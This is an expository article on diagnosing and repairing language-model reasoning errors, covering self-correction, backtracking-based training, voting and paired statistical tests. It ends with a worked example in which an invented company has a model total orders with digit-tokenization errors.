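Thought-ICS improved accuracy by 20 to 40% when an outside check identified which answers were wrong. However, a method that can retry until the check accepts its answer benefits from the extra attempts alone. Samanta and colleagues acknowledge that structured resampling might explain the results without any real self-correction. A fair test would compare Thought-ICS with the same number of fresh attempts from the beginning, under the same check.

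How far to go back depends on what went wrong. *The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026) describes two ways models fail at logic problems that ask whether a set of conditions can all be true together. Failing models gradually narrow down to repetitive checking when a solution exists, and choose the wrong procedure when there is none. Going back a few steps might be enough in the first case, but the second calls for starting over with a different method.

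### When a model checks its own work

Outside a test, we may not know which answers are wrong. In Thought-ICS with one self-check per round, the models changed 10.9% of the initially correct answers to wrong ones and corrected 6.2% of the initially wrong ones. These are percentages of different groups, so the net effect depends on the original accuracy. At these rates, accuracy would fall by about 4 percentage points if it started at 60%, and would rise if it started below about 36%.

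Stricter checking did not solve the problem. When models revised an answer only if all nine self-checks rejected it, they spoiled 6.0% of the right answers and corrected 3.5% of the wrong ones. Signs that a revision was likely to do harm were more useful. When a model judged its answer wrong but couldn't name a faulty step, revision spoiled 51.3% of the right answers and corrected only 2.0% of the wrong ones. Restoring the first answer in these cases, and whenever the model ran out of attempts, turned the average loss in accuracy into a gain.

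Hegde gives a general rule for when it pays to retry. Suppose that a detector flags some answers and a fraction π of them are wrong. If a retry repairs a share R of the wrong answers and spoils a share D of the right ones, it helps on balance only if πR is greater than (1 − π)D, which means

π > D / (R + D)

In Hegde's tests on Llama-2-7B-chat, R was 12.3%. If retrying also made half of the flagged correct answers wrong, about 80% of the flagged answers would have to be wrong for the retries to break even. The detector flagged 540 of 1,319 questions. Even if all 540 answers had been wrong, retrying would have corrected only about 66 of them, or 5% of the test. Better detection alone could not have raised the model's first-attempt accuracy of 27.8% by much.

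A more elaborate check exposed many errors that checking the equations had missed. Hegde turned each solution into a small program, changed one number in the question, and compared the program's result with the model's answer to the changed question. In the egg problem, when the price was raised to $5, the program returned 205 and the model answered 450, so the solution failed. Of the solutions that passed, 60.6% were correct, compared with 31.6% of all the solutions tested. But the test rejected 45.5% of the correct solutions, and no retry policy based on either check improved accuracy significantly.

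### Training from the faulty step

Backtracking can also be part of a model's training. Reinforcement learning on final answers usually gives every token in a solution the same credit or blame, even those in sound steps before an error. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tried to focus training on the part that needed to change.

In their method, SRPO, the model makes four ordinary attempts at a problem. It also takes a failed attempt, names the first faulty step, and writes four new continuations from just before it. Each solution receives a reward r of 1 or 0, and its training signal is

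A = (r − mean reward of its group) / (standard deviation of the group)

The new continuations share the same opening, so the signal applies only to the text after it. A second method, RRPO, differed only in choosing the step at random. The ordinary training method, GRPO, used eight complete attempts.

The researchers trained two models on 400 olympiad problems and tested them on ten sets of questions. SRPO did best on seven sets with Qwen2.5-14B and on six with OLMo-3-7B, while random resets did about as well as ordinary training. In a separate programming test, SRPO reached the same success rates two to three times as fast as the other methods. Finding the faulty step therefore seems to matter more than the reset itself.

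The source of the improvement is less certain. On olympiad problems, the kind used for training, Qwen scored 26.0% before SRPO and 25.5% after it. Its largest gains were on other subjects, such as physics, and these varied widely between training runs. The programming test gives more direct evidence for better choice of steps. About half of the prefixes OLMo chose were clean. From those, at least one of four continuations succeeded 28.7% of the time, compared with 16.3% when the error remained.

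### When hardly any attempt succeeds

All these repairs depend on the model sometimes finding a right answer, which it hardly ever does when the failure comes from a capability gap. If an attempt succeeds 1% of the time, 50 attempts will include at least one success 39% of the time, but a majority vote will almost certainly discard it. Backtracking also helps little, because the chance of success was already low before the first step.

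Reinforcement learning has the same problem. If all the attempts in a group fail, every reward equals the average and the training signal is zero. With a 1% success rate, this happens in 92% of groups of eight. The best reinforcement-learning method tested by Xu and Wang raised the share of puzzles solved on one attempt from 35.8% to 66.0%, but the share solved at least once in 16 attempts rose only from 73.7% to 76.6%. Training mostly made the model more reliable on puzzles it could already solve occasionally.

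A true gap therefore needs information from outside the model's own attempts, such as worked solutions from a person, a stronger model or a program, or practice on easier problems that the model sometimes solves. Otherwise, the practical choice is to give the task to a stronger model. Before switching, it's worth checking that the attempts didn't run out of space. It's also worth checking that the model still fails when the same problem is encoded differently, because a misread prompt can cause the same repeated failures as a missing skill.

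### Predicting which intervention will work

A failed attempt that showed what to try next would save much of this trial and error. In *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable*, Islah, Abbes and colleagues (2026) looked for this information in the probabilities that a model assigned to its tokens, without using the meaning of the text. Most of their models had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

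They compared retrying with four ways of changing the model's choice of tokens. One increased randomness at a suspicious point. The other three mixed the model's scores with those of its ancestor, the version from before its later training, at that point, at a random point or throughout:

mixed score = 0.7 × model's score + 0.3 × ancestor's score

Suppose the model scores "add" at 3 and "multiply" at 2, while the ancestor scores them at 0 and 4. The mixed scores are 2.1 and 2.6, so "multiply" now leads. Increasing randomness instead would make "multiply" more likely than before, but "add" would still be the more likely choice. Mixing might therefore correct a mistake that the model makes confidently.

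Retrying was enough for 43% of the 1,423 failures, and none of the five methods worked for 20%. In the remaining 37%, a retry failed at least half of the time and another method did better by at least 5 percentage points. The researchers then applied a fixed rule to the failed attempts. Under this rule, the repair was mixing throughout if the disagreement with the ancestor was spread through the text, mixing in one place if the disagreement was concentrated there, and more randomness if other tokens had enough probability at the worst point.

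| Choice of method | Success, all failures | Success, the 37% |
|---|---|---|
| Always retry | 37.2% | 16.3% |
| Rule based on probabilities | 37.3% | 28.5% |
| Best method for each problem, known afterwards | 51.4% | 46.8% |

The rule gained 12.2 points on the 37% but lost 7.2 points on the other failures, so it only tied with retrying overall. The researchers selected the 37% by looking at which methods had worked, and any alternative to retrying would tend to look good on problems chosen because some alternative had beaten it. Using the gain in practice would require recognizing these problems beforehand.

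The probabilities do seem to help predict when retrying will work. Islah and colleagues used them to sort failures into groups, and retrying rescued 65.1% of the failures in one group but only 39.6% in another. This helps with choosing a type of intervention, but predictions of the best method for a single problem were no better than a simple baseline's. None of the five methods changed the prompt's tokens, so some of the 20% of failures that seemed beyond rescue may have been mechanical errors that re-encoding would have fixed.

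### Why narrow changes work better than a general push

The most successful internal repairs have had a narrow target. When a line of code needs a third closing parenthesis, the useful change is the same whatever the code does. TCR has a harder task because the right name varies, but the model's own signal supplies the name.

Steering towards "correctness" requires one fixed vector to do much more. One medical answer might need a different fact and another a different inference, while a word problem might need addition instead of multiplication. The average difference between right and wrong solutions doesn't specify how to make each of these changes, and it may mostly reflect how hard the questions were. This would explain why Liu's fixed directions corrected some answers and spoiled others, whereas a small network whose correction depended on the current state had modest success. Mixing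 in an ancestor's scores is similarly flexible, because those scores change with every token.

The explanation is plausible but not settled, since these experiments used different models and tasks. A fair test would apply both kinds of change to the same errors. Narrow changes can fail too, as RASteer did on addition in GPT-2 XL, presumably because there was no reliable signal for it to amplify.

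### A first repair for each origin

The table below gives a repair to try first for each origin. The last column lists results that should prompt a different repair or a new diagnosis.

| Origin | First repair | Supporting evidence | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical: ordinary tokens obscure digits or letters | Re-encode the number or word, or have the model write it out first | Regrouping digits raised Llama-3.1-8B from 36.5% to 70.2% on ten-digit sums | The answer is still wrong when the model has a correct transcription |
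| Mechanical: an under-trained token | Substitute other tokens that spell the same text | This repaired 85.1% of glitch-token failures on average in ten models | The model still can't repeat the word |
| Execution slip in arithmetic | Use a calculator or run the working as code | Countdown accuracy rose from 50.6% to 56.6% after reinforcement learning | Every calculation is correct but the answer is wrong |
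| Execution slip in recall on a familiar type of task | Adjust specific heads, if the weights are available | TCR raised Qwen2.5-7B from 41.7% to 48.5% over seven tasks | The change spoils about as many answers as it corrects |
| Reasoning-level: a bad turn | Vote over new attempts, or return to the last sound step | Clean prefixes led to two to four times as many corrections | New attempts agree on the same wrong answer |
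| Reasoning-level: a capability gap | Train on worked solutions or use a stronger model | Reinforcement learning raised success within 16 attempts only from 73.7% to 76.6% | The model still almost never solves new problems of the same kind |

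## A worked diagnosis from wrong answers to a repair

An imaginary company asks a model to total its orders. Every result for this company is invented, and findings from real experiments appear under the names of their papers or researchers. Each order lists several product codes, and the last three digits of a code give the price in dollars, so 4839027156 costs $156. Some lines are returns, whose price the model must subtract. On 200 test orders the model gets 68 totals wrong, an error rate of 34%. (A short program could add up the prices, but suppose that the totals are one part of a longer job that needs a language model.)

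The model's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, which turns this code into 483|902|715|6 and splits the price between two tokens. Grouping from the right gives 4|839|027|156, with the price in its own token.

### Looking at the errors before running anything

The easiest test uses the answers already collected. Half of the orders have 9- or 12-digit codes, for which the two groupings are identical. The model gets 16 of those 100 orders wrong, compared with 52 of the 100 orders with 10- or 11-digit codes.

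Real models show a similar pattern. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) had several models add numbers of up to 100 digits. GPT-5, which groups digits in threes from the left, was significantly more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three. But the models that read one digit at a time misaligned the numbers more often overall, so longer tokens are not always worse.

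The wrong totals can also be informative. Bie and colleagues checked whether the first six digits of each wrong sum matched the sum produced by shifting one of the numbers by up to ten places before adding. A random answer would pass this check only about 0.002% of the time. The company could similarly recalculate each wrong total with 715 in place of 156. A match would suggest that the model took the price from the wrong token.

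### Counting fixes and breaks

The company then runs four tests on all 200 orders, starting with roughly the least effort. First, it repeats the original prompts unchanged. Second, it writes the codes with commas (4,839,027,156), which regroups the digits from the right. Third, it takes a majority vote over nine attempts at each order. Last, a program copies every code into the start of the model's working, one digit at a time. This last test needs few runs, but it requires more preparation and control over how the response begins.

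| Test (invented results) | Fixed | Broken | Error rate | Gain | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompts again | 8 | 7 | 33.5% | 0.005 | 0.3 |
| Digits regrouped | 36 | 6 | 19% | 0.15 | 4.6 |
| Majority vote | 10 | 4 | 31% | 0.03 | 1.6 |
| Correct transcription | 47 | 3 | 12% | 0.22 | 6.2 |

Regrouping leaves 68 − 36 + 6 = 38 wrong totals, or 19%. The error rate falls by 0.34 − 0.19 = 0.15, which is Boman's stage sensitivity for this change.

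To judge whether chance could explain a gain, the company compares the two answers to each order. Orders that stay right or stay wrong don't favour either version, as *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) points out in explaining McNemar's test, the usual test for such pairs. If regrouping made no difference on balance, each of the 42 changed answers would be equally likely to be a fix or a break. The difference between fixes and breaks would then have a standard deviation of √42, or about 6.5. The observed difference is 30, so

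z = (36 − 6) / √(36 + 6) = 30 / √42 ≈ 4.6

A difference this large in either direction would arise by chance about three times in a million. For voting, z = 6/√14 ≈ 1.6. With so few changed answers, an exact calculation is safer than z. The model-comparison program described in *evalci* (2026) switches to an exact calculation when fewer than 25 answers change. For voting, the exact calculation gives an 18% probability that chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 10 to 4.

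Voting may still be useful. The 95% interval for its gain runs from about −0.01 to 0.07, so it could do slight harm or help moderately. The interval for regrouping is 0.09 to 0.21.

These calculations treat the 200 orders as independent. If the company had made them by changing the codes in 20 basic orders, it would have to resample the 20 families of related orders, rather than single orders, to get a fair interval. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) does this for GSM-Symbolic, which has 50 variants of each of 100 word problems. An earlier team had reported lower accuracy on the variants across 25 models and concluded that the models could not really reason. Długosz and colleagues retested 20 of those models and found a significant change in only 8, even before correcting for the number of models. They also found that the variants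 contained larger numbers than the originals, which explained some of the drop.

Eight orders that had been wrong came out right in the unchanged rerun, so some of the 36 fixes from regrouping were probably due to chance too. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that variation between a model's answers to the same question is typically larger than variation due to the choice of questions. Averaging several runs of each version would reduce the first kind of variation.

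### What the three changes support

The gain from regrouping comes entirely from the codes of 10 and 11 digits, where wrong totals fall from 52 to 22. For codes of 9 and 12 digits, the commas don't change the groups, and three wrong totals become right while three right ones become wrong. The commas themselves therefore probably didn't help, though a run with separators in the wrong places would test this further. The evidence favours a mechanical error in reading the price.

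The small effect of voting fits that diagnosis, since new attempts tend to repeat a misreading. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives a formula for how much such repetition weakens a vote over N attempts:

effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two attempts. If ρ is 0.3, eight attempts are equivalent to only 2.6 independent ones. Agreement between attempts can therefore be misleading. Across five sets of questions, *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) found that two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match when a model's reasoning mode was on.

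Another useful check is whether the right total appears in any of the nine attempts. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, collected 16 answers to each of 150 competition problems from three models. When the majority was wrong, the right answer was among the 16 only 43% of the time. In the other cases, no method of choosing among the answers could have succeeded.

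The transcription has the largest effect but identifies the cause less precisely. It helps whether the early layers failed to separate the digits or they succeeded and the model then miscopied the code into its working, so the extra gain over regrouping could come from fixing either error. The 12% of orders that remain wrong point to a further problem, since the model now has the right digits in its context.

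### Why the gains don't add up

The gains from regrouping, voting and transcription add up to 0.15 + 0.03 + 0.22 = 0.40, which is more than the original error rate of 0.34, so the changes must be fixing many of the same orders. Of the 36 orders that regrouping fixed, 33 were also among the 47 that transcription fixed. Together the three changes fixed 52 different orders, although the separate counts add up to 93.

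The company also can't count on a combination to leave only the other 16 orders wrong, because each change breaks some right answers and nobody knows in advance which change an order needs. It has to test the combination directly. If regrouping and voting together give an error rate of 18%, voting lowers the error rate by only 1 percentage point once the digits are regrouped, which hardly justifies nine times as many runs.

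### The orders that no test fixed

The 16 remaining orders are few enough to read. The company first checks its reference totals and finds that two are wrong. It then keeps the transcription in place and uses a calculator for the addition, which corrects seven more orders. Some of these may have contained both a misread price and a wrong sum, so neither repair was enough alone. In five others, the model added the price of a return instead of subtracting it. The last two have no clear explanation.

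The seven sums call for a calculator or a program. In Ma and Zhang's experiment, the models also wrote eight programs for each problem. When at least six programs agreed on an answer different from the majority vote, switching to the programs' answer fixed 2.59 answers per 100 and broke none. But Bie and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro still made some errors when it could run code, because it didn't use the tool or miscopied the result.

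The five returns need a change to the instructions or the layout of the working. The company should test that change on many more returns, because five are enough to suggest a hypothesis but too few to confirm it.

### When to look inside the model

So far, the company has needed only text prompts and, for the transcription, control over the start of the response. The table shows which steps depend on access to the model:

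| Step | Closed model | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Find out how the tokenizer groups digits | Sometimes, by counting tokens | Read the tokens directly |
| Regroup the digits | Add separators to the text | Also supply different tokens for unchanged text |
| Rerun and vote | Yes | Yes |
| Supply a transcription | In the prompt, or in the working if the provider allows it | Anywhere in the working |
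| Continue from a chosen step | Only if the provider allows it | Yes |
| Read, patch or switch off activations | No | Yes |

Bie and colleagues used token counts to study Claude Opus 4.1, a closed model. Anthropic's counting tool reported one more token for every three digits, which indicates that the tokenizer splits numbers into groups of three. The count would be the same whether the grouping started from the left or the right, so finding the direction requires another test, such as regrouping the digits.

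The company has little reason to examine activations here. Patching might show whether the early layers failed to separate the digits or a later layer fetched the wrong ones, but the company would write the codes with commas either way. Examining activations is worthwhile when the weights are available and the remaining explanations call for different repairs, or when someone plans to change the network itself. Patching also requires closely matched orders that succeed, to compare with the failing ones. Prompts alone are not enough to support a claim about the mechanism, and Długosz and colleagues acknowledge that confirming their explanations would require activation patching or circuit tracing.

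### A different pattern

Suppose another model also gets 68 of the 200 orders wrong. Regrouping fixes 7 and breaks 6, and the transcription does no better. Majority voting fixes 41 and breaks 5, which lowers the error rate to 16% (z = 36/√46 ≈ 5.3).

The model evidently reads most codes well enough and has a method that usually works, but it makes different errors on different attempts. Voting across attempts can correct such errors, and *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites a gain of 17.9 percentage points from it on GSM8K.

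Voting alone can't distinguish an execution slip from a reasoning error, because both can vary between attempts. The company therefore takes the 68 wrong solutions and recalculates their sums with a program, leaving the steps unchanged. This corrects only nine of them. In most of the others, the model skipped a line or failed to treat a returned item as a return, so a calculator would be the wrong repair.

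Voting is a reasonable first repair, but it takes nine runs per order. Having the model list every line with its price and a plus or minus sign before it adds anything might take less computation. Długosz and colleagues tried a similar layout, with the headings "Given", "To find" and "Solution". With simple rewording, Gemma-2b, a small open-weight model, did significantly worse on the altered problems, but with the headings the difference was no longer significant. They suggest that the layout helped it keep track of which value belonged to what. With the same change, however, Llama-3-8B became much less accurate and often gave no answer. The company should therefore count fixes and breaks for the new layout too, and stay with voting unless the layout works nearly as well.

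### When a misread number leads to a bad plan

Now suppose that orders over $1,000 get $100 off. One order comes to $640, but the model takes the $156 item to cost $715 and gets a total of $1,199. Its working begins, "This is a large order, so the discount applies", and it answers $1,099. The model applied the right rule correctly, but to the wrong total, although someone reading the first line would call this a reasoning error.

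To find where the failure begins, the company corrects one thing at a time. When it tells the model not to apply the discount, the model answers $1,199, which is still wrong. When it instead regroups the digits and says nothing about the discount, the model answers $640 and doesn't apply the discount. Regrouping is the first repair to try because it corrects both the number and the plan, while the instruction about the discount corrects only the plan.

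Regrouping may not be enough for every order. Shrestha and colleagues describe a model that copied all the numbers correctly but chose the wrong operation. When 12,947,038 tadpoles hid under a rock, it added them to the visible ones instead of subtracting them. The larger numbers seem to have made the right plan less likely without ruling it out. In one attempt, Gemma 2 2B used correct logic on 74% of problems with numbers of the original length and 59% of those with numbers in the millions. With 48 attempts, it used correct logic at least once on 92% of the original-length problems and 94% of those with numbers in the millions. If the model's working contains the right prices after regrouping but it still applies the discount wrongly, the company should treat those orders as planning errors and try voting or a clearer layout.

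### Confirming the repair on new orders

The company chose regrouping because of its results on the first 200 orders, so those orders can't give an unbiased estimate of its benefit. It should test regrouping on new orders, after deciding on the prompt, the model version, the measure of success and the number of orders. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) uses this procedure to measure a harm instead of a benefit. It registers in advance the expected rate at which voting lowers accuracy on hard science problems, then confirms that rate on 151 held-out problems.

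How many orders the company needs depends on the size of the gain. For an 80% chance of detecting a gain Δ at the usual 5% level, when a share d of the answers changes, the approximate number is

n = 7.84 × (d − Δ²) / Δ²

For regrouping, d was 42/200 = 0.21 and Δ was 0.15, which gives about 65 orders. For voting, d was 0.07 and Δ was 0.03, which gives about 600. The first estimates may be too optimistic, so it is sensible to collect more. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) suggests at least 1,000 questions for a new general test, but detecting a large gain on paired items takes far fewer.

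The company collects 400 new orders, half of them with codes of 9 or 12 digits, and includes many whose totals are close to $1,000. It runs each order with and without commas. The original prompts give 132 wrong totals. Adding commas corrects 62 of these but introduces errors in 12 totals that were right, which leaves 82 wrong. The error rate falls from 33% to 20.5%, with z = 50/√74 ≈ 5.8.

This confirms that the repair works on orders of this kind. The company also wrote down two further predictions beforehand, based on the diagnosis. The gain should come from the codes of 10 and 11 digits, and wrongly applied discounts should become less common there without any change to the discount instructions. If accuracy improved equally for every length of code, the company could still keep the commas, but it would need another explanation of why they help.
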